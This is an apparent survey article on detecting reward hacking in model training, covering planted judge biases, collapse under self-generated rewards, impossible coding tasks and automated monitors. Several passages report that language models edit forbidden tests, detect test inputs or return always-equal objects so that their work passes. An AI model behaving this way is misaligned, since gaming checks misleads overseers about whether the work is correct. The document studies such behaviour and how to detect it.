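Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the true reward can change direction at most once under best-of-$n$ and similar methods. The theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose proxy scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a response has a true reward of 1 if its score is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward rises to 0.61 at $n = 3$, falls to 0.05 at $n = 50$ and rises to 0.99 at $n = 5{,}000$. A team that stopped after seeing the early fall would miss the later gain, and more irregular errors in the proxy could add more changes of direction.

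The true reward can also stay flat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Wahi also points out that an exploit may be present from the start, in which case there is no turning point to find.

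### Six hacked runs out of eight

Some developers reward a language model with scores from a judge, a second language model that marks each response against written criteria. Judges have hidden preferences, for long or flattering answers for example, and in ordinary training these are hard to separate from quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by planting a preference of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the specified reward

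$$J_{\text{spec}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The clean score serves as the true reward, although the ordinary judge may have biases too.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. They ran four experiments on each dataset, each with a bonus for a different feature: specific words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself, or a fixed layout.

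In six of the eight runs, the specified reward kept climbing while the clean reward fell or levelled off. To date the onset, Wang and colleagues looked for the first step at which the average gap between the rewards reached a threshold and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps between 0.08 and 0.12 and shares between 15 and 30 per cent, and chose the onset that came up most often.

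| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

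The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It is the odds that a successful response contained the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful one. If 20 per cent of successful responses and 30 per cent of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be $(0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7)$, or about 0.58.

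Within each dataset, hacking started later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good responses that contain it, so the model soon produces it more often. The clean reward does little to reinforce a feature that appears mostly in bad responses, so the model takes longer to discover the bonus. The pattern also held in the runs they repeated with a bonus of 0.3 or 1. It is tentative because it rests on only six onsets, and it does not hold perfectly across the two datasets. Specific words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset.

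After its onset, hacking spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. In five runs, the frequency of the feature rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of the high-scoring responses. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model directly for each feature 300 times, it produced the specific words every time, the blessing phrases and self-praise at least 95 per cent of the time, and the layout only 66 per cent of the time.

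The speed of the rise would not show whether the model is hacking the reward. If the feature spreads to another 40% of all responses, the bonus adds 0.2 to the average specified reward. An improvement of 0.2 in the clean score over the same period would produce the same slope.

The runs with blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench showed no hacking. Their rewards were just as misspecified as the others, since each added 0.5 for an irrelevant feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the model's responses for it to discover the bonus during the run. *Checking the Checkers* similarly notes that a model too weak to produce the behaviour an error rewards cannot exploit that error. A curve from such a run can reflect real improvement, but training for longer or starting from another model might still lead to hacking under the same reward.

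In separate tests, the hacked models scored lower than models trained without a planted bias. On an instruction-following benchmark, the three hacked VerInstruct models scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 31.7 for the original model and 33.3 for a model trained without a planted bias. Results on HealthBench were more mixed. The original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The model that learned self-praise fell to 36.1, but those that learned specific words or blessing phrases rose slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2.

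### Rewards from the model's own answers

A reward can also lack outside information about correctness. In majority voting, a language model answers the same question many times, and every response that agrees with the most common answer earns a reward of 1. This method needs no answer key, but the reward measures agreement instead of correctness.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B-Base and three sets of competition math problems. At first, the model trained on majority votes did as well as the one trained on correct answers, or better. Later, its specified reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The paper also tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence under different training settings, nearly all of which eventually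 led to a decline. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Their theory explains why the curve keeps rising. Let $p$ be the share of responses that give the most common answer, which is also the average specified reward. If the model fully optimised one round of votes, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from its current behaviour, the share would become

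$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a share of 0.40 would grow to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. If the most common answer stays the same, the share approaches 1.

Suppose the model's most common answer starts at 40 per cent on each of two questions. That answer is right on the first question but wrong on the second, where the right answer starts at 30 per cent. After three full rounds, the specified reward has followed the same curve on both questions, but accuracy has risen from 40 to 93 per cent on the first and fallen from 30 to about 3 per cent on the second.

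He and colleagues saw much the same in real training on single problems, using a reward for confidence. In 22 of 25 cases, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the answer was correct. The effect on other problems was less predictable. In another test, they trained one at a time on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and the model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. A wrong reward on the training questions thus doesn't always lower performance elsewhere. They also found that small datasets could prevent the collapse.

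The five rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy declined gradually under majority voting and under self-certainty, which rewards predictions far from a uniform distribution. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token (a word or part of one) multiplies the probability by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, a 10-token response has a probability of about 0.35, and a 100-token response about 0.00003. Two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. A curve of average reward does not show response length, so plotting length as well would have helped to distinguish some of these failures.

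### Improvement under random rewards

Conversely, a model can appear to improve when the reward is nearly useless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
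| Random | 21.4 |
| Required format only | 13.8 |

If every response has the same chance of a random reward, the reward curve is flat apart from noise. In one case, the model's measured accuracy rose by more than 21 percentage points, though a reader would conclude from the reward curve that it had learned nothing.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the training algorithm, which clips large changes in the probability of a response. Clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, even if the reward carries no information. One such habit in this model is reasoning in the style of computer code. If the habit also helps with mathematics, accuracy rises.

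Later work challenged both the explanation and the size of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found that random rewards did little for a Llama model and eventually made it worse. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model gained only slightly. The paper also found that the original model's starting accuracy was probably too low because the test format did not suit it. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing each paper's starting scores with official or standardised results for the same models.

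The model's training data may also have included the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

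Memorisation may not fully explain why random rewards can help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that clipping makes the model's responses more predictable, but that greater predictability alone does not improve accuracy. It offers a model of how random rewards could help even on problems the language model has not memorised. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

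A more recent experiment separates the effect of the prompt from that of the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training language models on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The coin tosses carried no information about correctness in either case, so both learning curves were expected to be flat.

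The evidence for large gains from random rewards is therefore weaker than it appears in the original table, and it may depend heavily on one family of models. But even a gain that came only from a better answer format would show that measured accuracy can rise under an uninformative reward, so better benchmark results after training do not prove that the reward was sound.

### Jumps, plateaus and late acceleration

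Late acceleration in the specified reward seems the most promising sign of hacking. In CHERRL, self-praise took hold after more than 450 steps and then spread quickly, which gave the reward a new source of growth. But blessing phrases took hold at step 68, when the reward may still be rising rapidly because the model is getting better at the task, and the fixed layout spread too slowly to cause a sharp rise.

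Average reward can also accelerate late in training when the reward is correctly specified. Suppose a task has ten parts and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if all ten are right. Even if its chance of getting each part right improves steadily, its average reward rises abruptly.

| Chance of getting each part right | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

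The reward here is exactly what the designer wants, and the jump comes from counting only complete successes. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a maze agent's return stayed at zero for one very long episode before climbing, even though its reward was correct. An agent with a correct reward can also improve suddenly when it discovers a better strategy, just as a traffic agent with a misspecified one might when it discovers that blocking the slip road raises its reward.

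Plateaus are also hard to interpret. Under majority voting, the specified reward must level off near 1 once the model almost always gives the same answer, right or wrong. In Pan and colleagues' experiments with finer controls and more infection tests, agents reached similar specified rewards but different true rewards. A random reward is flat from the first step, while the model may improve, get worse or stay the same. A smooth, steady rise doesn't show that the reward is right either, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments the specified reward kept rising after the true reward had peaked.

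A feature of the curve is still useful if it is more common in hacked runs than in honest ones. Suppose late acceleration occurred in 60 per cent of hacked runs and 20 per cent of honest ones. An observer who initially thought a run had a 20 per cent chance of being hacked would raise that estimate to 43 per cent after seeing late acceleration. The six hacked CHERRL runs cannot supply these rates, because Wang and colleagues planted the biases themselves and did not count how often honest runs have similar curves.

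Pan et al. and Wang et al. also built detectors for reward hacking, but these used the agents' actions or the text of their responses. Neither group tested whether someone who saw only the specified reward could tell which runs were hacked.

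## What must be known besides the curve to make it a test?

The CoastRunners boat scored more than any agent could by finishing the course normally. Someone who knew that limit could have seen from the learning curve that something was wrong. Such a limit is an *honest ceiling*, the highest specified reward an agent can earn by doing what the designers want. This is consistent with the independence argument, because the ceiling gives information about the true reward that the curve does not contain.

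### A score that honest work cannot reach

Designers rarely know the ceiling of an ordinary task, but Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built coding tasks whose ceiling is zero. They started from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, both graded by automatic tests. A language model then altered the tests to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the "one-off" version of the test requires 5, and the "conflicting" version requires both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, and to stop and report the problem if the tests are flawed. An agent that does this never passes, so any pass indicates a shortcut.

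Each version contains 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some of the eight models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others also wrote code that detected the test's input, counted the test's calls to it, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

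A low pass rate doesn't prove that a reward is sound, because the rate depends heavily on the setup. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92 to 1 per cent. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the model flag a faulty task and quit cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Hiding the tests brought pass rates close to zero, though the tests still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

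The ceiling also needs checking. Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered SWE-bench test that the original correct solution could pass, or that passed with no change to the code. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench, so they could not check those tasks the same way. A few faulty alterations could explain GPT-5's 2.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, which is only three tasks, but not 76 per cent.

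During training, a team could periodically score the agent on tasks it can pass only by taking a shortcut, and plot the scores beside the learning curve. The agent must not train on these scores, because rewarding a pass would teach the shortcut. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks before and after training it in coding environments with exploitable rewards. Its pass rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent.

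Other benchmarks plant shortcuts in tasks that an agent can also do honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds shortcuts whose use a program can detect with certainty. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants them in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 20.8 to 76.1 per cent of solutions as reward hacking, depending on the agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported. The tasks differ, so neither result shows how a model would behave under another reward.

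### When the ceiling is only probable

Most ceilings are less firm than zero. An experienced designer might know only that honest agents seldom score above a certain level. Bayes' rule shows how much a score above that level should count. The numbers here are invented. Say that 20 per cent of rewards are misspecified, and that a score this high occurs in 5 per cent of honest runs and 60 per cent of runs with a misspecified reward. Then

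$$P(\text{misspecified} \mid \text{high score}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.75.$$

Out of 1,000 runs, 200 have a misspecified reward, and 120 of those score this high. Of the 800 runs with a correctly specified reward, 40 also score this high. Three-quarters of the high scores therefore come from runs with a misspecified reward.

The probability of misspecification depends strongly on how many honest runs reach this score. If 15 per cent of them did instead of 5, the probability would be 50 per cent. A score below the level is weaker evidence against misspecification. It lowers the probability from 20 to about 10 per cent, because 80 of the 200 misspecified runs also stay below the level.

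### Occasional measurements of the true reward

A team without a ceiling can have people inspect a sample of the agent's work. Suppose they do this at two *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the agent from different points in training, and judge each piece of work a success or a failure. The standard approximation for the number of samples needed at each checkpoint is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

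where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ keeps the chance of reporting a change when there is none at 5 per cent. The value $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The square bracket measures how much the two results vary by luck.

For a fall from 70 to 60 per cent, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.45 / 0.01$, or about 353 samples per checkpoint. The measured difference has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The team reports a fall if the measured success rate drops by more than 7 points, and a true drop of 10 points will exceed that threshold four times in five.

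| True success rate | Samples per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Falls from 70% to 50% | 90 |
| Falls from 70% to 60% | 353 |
| Falls from 70% to 65% | 1,374 |

Halving the fall roughly quadruples the work, so audits suit large failures better than slow declines.

Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. If the team compares 20 later checkpoints with the same first one, the tests overlap, and the chance is lower but still well above 5 per cent. The team could divide the 5 per cent among the 20 tests, using a level of 0.25 per cent for each. That raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 3.02 and the sample to about 672 per checkpoint. Alternatively, the team could confirm each alarm with a fresh audit of both checkpoints. This removes most false alarms, but the original and fresh audits would both detect a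 real fall of 10 points only 64 per cent of the time.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors judge correctly. If they misjudge one in ten successes and one in ten failures, true rates of 70 and 60 per cent appear as 66 and 58 per cent, and the required sample grows from 353 to about 574.

Inspecting more samples does not help if the inspectors cannot see what matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes a small study in which two of its authors rated video clips of simulated robots. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. One robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the environment's own reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from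 video, so auditing another thousand clips might not reveal such a problem.

An audit is more informative alongside the learning curve. If audited success and specified reward both fall, the agent has probably just become worse at its task. If audited success falls while specified reward rises, the specified reward favours behaviour the designers do not want.

### What earlier runs can predict

The obvious source for the 5 and 60 per cent in the Bayes calculation is earlier runs in which someone checked whether the agent was hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used such runs to predict the onset of hacking in a run that had not yet started. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's responses are hacks.

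The models learn to solve programming problems. In the main experiment, the prompt states that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but does not show it. A model can therefore write its own version that approves any solution. A response earns 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own. A correct program and a successful hack both earn 3.5, so a curve of average reward cannot distinguish them.

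SimHack works with the probabilities of different behaviours instead of the model's billions of parameters:

1. *Behavioural state.* For each prompt, the simulator stores the probability that the response is correct, a hack or something else. Deng and colleagues estimate the starting values by sampling the model 1,024 times per prompt before training.
2. *Sampled outcomes.* At each step, the simulator takes the prompts that the training plan prescribes and draws a set of responses for each, usually 16, from the stored probabilities.
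3. *Fitted update.* It compares the reward of each response with the average for that prompt, as the training algorithm does, and changes the probabilities accordingly. A hack on one prompt can also make hacks on other prompts more likely. The sizes of these effects come from fitting the simulator to earlier runs.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the end of the planned run. A hundred simulated runs give a range of possible onsets.

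A model's responses to a prompt might start at 20 per cent correct, 5 per cent hacks and 75 per cent other. Training changes the log odds of each behaviour against "other". Adding 1 to the log odds of hacks raises their share to 12.5 per cent, and adding 3 raises it to 51 per cent. Training can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced one. If 5 per cent of responses are hacks, a sample of 16 includes at least one hack 56 per cent of the time, and a sample of 64 does so 96 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues found that drawing more responses per prompt can make the onset of hacking earlier. They also found that the initial hacking rate was not enough to predict onset, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the threshold.

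Their dataset contains 325 runs across two model sizes, but the main test used only part of it. They fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans, each of which they had run 10 times. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across the eight plans was 0.85. Real runs vary so much that using five actual runs of a plan to predict the other five was less accurate than using the simulator, with an error of 23.5 per cent and a rank correlation of 0.67.

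Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight plans, presumably because hacking never reached the threshold and the onset defaulted to the last step. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9 per cent.

SimHack learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled each response, with the help of tests that the model cannot see, rather than from reward curves. It also needs labelled responses from the new model before training, and the new run must use the same pool of prompts. Within those limits, a team could use it to decide when to start distrusting a rising curve, and so where to concentrate its audits. Deng and colleagues used it to choose prompt orders that would delay hacking. Under the four orders they chose, hacking began 96.6 per cent later, on average, than under four baseline orders.

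If designers know which shortcut to expect, they may be able to predict the outcome without earlier runs. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a program has a bug. The answer "correct" always earns $b$, while "buggy" earns $r$ only if the model also gives an input that makes the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, then on a buggy program the true answer earns $pr$ on average, and bluffing by answering "correct" earns $b$. In seven conditions, which also covered logic problems and school mathematics, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost every time.

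One of their code models started with $p = 0.735$. With $r = 1$, the ratio $pr/b$ is 1.47 if a bluff is worth $b = 0.5$, but 0.92 if it is worth 0.8, which is below 1 and puts the run at risk. Some runs with a ratio just below 1 recovered because the model became better at finding bugs. A very high ratio caused a different error. At $pr/b = 3$, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

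### A second evaluator

A team can also score the same work with a second evaluator and plot both curves. Each score equals the true success rate plus that evaluator's error, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the true rate and leaves only the difference between the errors. In an invented example, true success falls from 70 to 60 per cent while the training evaluator's score rises.

| | Start of training | End, separate errors | End, shared errors |
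|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Training evaluator | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| Second evaluator | 71% | 62% | 88% |
| Gap (points) | 1 | 28 | 2 |

A gap of 28 points shows that at least one evaluator has become less accurate, but not which one. The same gap would appear if a second evaluator wrongly rejected correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. In the last column, both evaluators overrate the agent's work, so the gap stays small even though nearly a third of the work is wrongly accepted. Tian and colleagues' two-score test can fail for the same reason.

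Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran a coding benchmark in a standard setup and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.2 per cent of the tasks in the standard setup and 82.0 per cent in the stricter one. Cursor attributes such gaps largely to reward hacking, and says that its own model's standard score on another benchmark reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. This is a vendor's own comparison of finished models, but subtracting the strict score from the standard one would also work on checkpoints from a training run.

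Developers sometimes build the second evaluator into the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model-based judge that inspected every submission that passed the tests. Submissions that the judge classified as successful hacks received no reward. But the agent then trains against the judge as well as the tests, so the judge's verdict is no longer an independent check, and the team needs a third evaluator to find hacks that pass both.

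Evaluators can share errors even when different people build them. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a reward based on tests also rewards programs with bugs the tests miss. A second set of tests written from the same incomplete specification may well miss the same bugs. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model that judged robots from video scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. A different model given the same clips would have had the same problem. The researchers found the problem by looking at the clips themselves, then rendered them again. An independent evaluator therefore needs different information about the work, such as force sensor readings in addition to video, more than it needs a different design.

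### Revising a reward until training looks good

All these checks are harder to interpret if the designers have already changed the reward in response to the results. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports trial-and-error design in all eight publications whose authors described their process.

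Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent of participants added something to it.

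Of the participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were valid, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. Most participants had ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this never eats, so it earns no true reward, but its learning curve would still settle well above zero.

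By revising their rewards, participants also fitted them to a particular algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes under one algorithm, and submitted one that produced about 1,000. Separately, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The rewards' rankings by true performance under the two discount factors were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Good training results with one setup are therefore weak evidence that the reward would work in another.

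Selecting rewards by their curves can also make misspecification more common among the rewards a team keeps. If shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended task, a good-looking curve could be as strong a sign of misspecification as late acceleration was in the earlier invented example. If a team then tried new rewards until a curve looked good, the chance of keeping a misspecified one would rise from 20 to 43 per cent. All the kept rewards would have good-looking curves, so a reader could not tell from a curve's look which ones were misspecified.

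The other checks weaken in the same way if the team revises the reward until it passes them. A check that wrongly passes 10 per cent of bad rewards has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten independent bad rewards. The last check should therefore rely on a measurement the team did not use in the revisions.

Language models now automate this process by writing several candidate rewards, training an agent on each, and revising the best one. Many of these systems choose the best reward by a benchmark score, which can itself be a faulty reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 agents trained on simulated humanoid tasks. Nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reference reward, but raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Two simple scripts, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much.

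*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes judging a reward by whether it ranks behaviours as a person does, but warns that this can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not match what they believe. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one as the true measure of the task, for evaluation, and the other as a setting of the learning algorithm that designers may adjust freely. The true measure was easy to write down in their grid world, but they acknowledge that it is hard to specify in many tasks.

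## How much better do detectors do that read behaviour or internal states?

In one Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. Their high reward would have made their learning curves look like success, but anyone watching the screen would have seen that the plane never moved.

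People can't check every episode or response in a large training run, so researchers have built automatic detectors that read an agent's actions, its text or the numbers inside its network. These detectors often do much better than guessing, but each relies on some knowledge of what good or bad behaviour looks like.

### Distance from a trusted policy

In 2022, Pan and colleagues introduced Polynomaly, an early benchmark for such detectors. The detector gets a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. It must then judge whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. The benchmark contains 74 traffic and pandemic policies, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

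The basic detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals. At each pause, they compare the probabilities $P$ that it gives to the possible actions with the probabilities $Q$ that the trusted policy would give in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

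where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the two policies agree completely and about 0.69 if they have no action in common. In the pandemic simulation, for example, a policy can tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions. If the trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the unknown policy gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.31. The other measure, the Hellinger distance, compares the square roots of the probabilities. The detector then scores the whole policy by the mean or the range of these distances over the run.

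Pan and colleagues report each detector's *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, as would relying on a learning curve that is equally likely under a sound reward and a faulty one.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
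|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The results range from 45.2 to 88.9 per cent, and every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task. Both averages are little better than chance on the merge where larger agents stop their cars on the slip road, although this is the most obvious failure to a human observer.

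On the pandemic task, the range works much better than the averages. This may be because the problematic policies differ from the trusted one mainly on the few days when they tighten restrictions early, and averaging over 200 days dilutes that difference. But a user would need labelled examples of problematic policies to find out which detector suits a task, and with those, they would have less need for a trusted policy.

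The samples are also small. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs. The best detectors rank 17 of these pairs correctly. Changing one acceptable policy's score could shift the AUROC by up to 33 percentage points.

A more basic problem is that a policy's distance from the trusted one doesn't show whether it is harmful. A policy that managed traffic better than the trusted one would have to act differently, and the detector might flag it for that. Since training is usually meant to improve on existing policies, a useful detector has to tell improvement from hacking.

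### Reading the log of a training run

Wang and colleagues tested a language-model agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs from CHERRL, their environment with planted judge preferences. The logs contain prompts, responses, scores and the marking criteria for each training step. The researchers removed the clean scores, the separate bonuses and anything else that would identify the planted feature.

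The agent decides for itself which parts of the log to read, but its successful searches follow a common pattern:

1. It samples responses from the beginning, middle and end of training and looks for differences.
2. It guesses at a shortcut. In one of the health runs, for instance, late responses often closed by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more.
3. It writes code to measure how often the suspected feature appears at different steps.
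4. It narrows the search to the steps where the feature becomes common, and reads high-scoring responses there.
5. It reports an onset with its evidence, or ends without an alarm if no guess holds up.

Wang and colleagues compared this agent with two simpler monitors. Each reads three responses, including the model's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges every step separately. One also sees the responses' scores.

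| Run | Reference onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Monitor | Monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed | Missed |
| HealthBench, specific words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed | Missed |
| VerInstruct, specific words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed | Missed |
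| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |

The best version of the agent found all six onsets, with a total error of 120 steps. The fixed layout accounts for 82 of these steps, and the other five runs account for 38. The fixed layout spread so gradually that its reference onset is uncertain by up to 142 steps.

Comparing training steps seems to make the difference. A friendly closing is unremarkable in a single health answer, but it becomes suspicious when most high-scoring answers have one and few did at the start of training. A monitor that judges each step separately cannot detect that change.

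The results of the monitor with scores help show how useful the learning curve is, because the curve is an average of those scores. Seeing the scores did not help the monitor. It missed the same three runs, and its total error on the others was 300 steps, compared with 217 without scores. Both monitors' answers typically varied by more than 100 steps between repeated trials, so the scores may not have made the monitor worse. The lack of benefit makes sense, because a good response and a successful hack both score highly.

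Scores may still help some detectors despite the result of this comparison. The monitor never compared scores from different steps, so it did not use the shape of the curve. The log-reading agent could compare scores across steps, and it also used them to choose which successful responses to read. Testing the same agent without scores would show how much they contribute.

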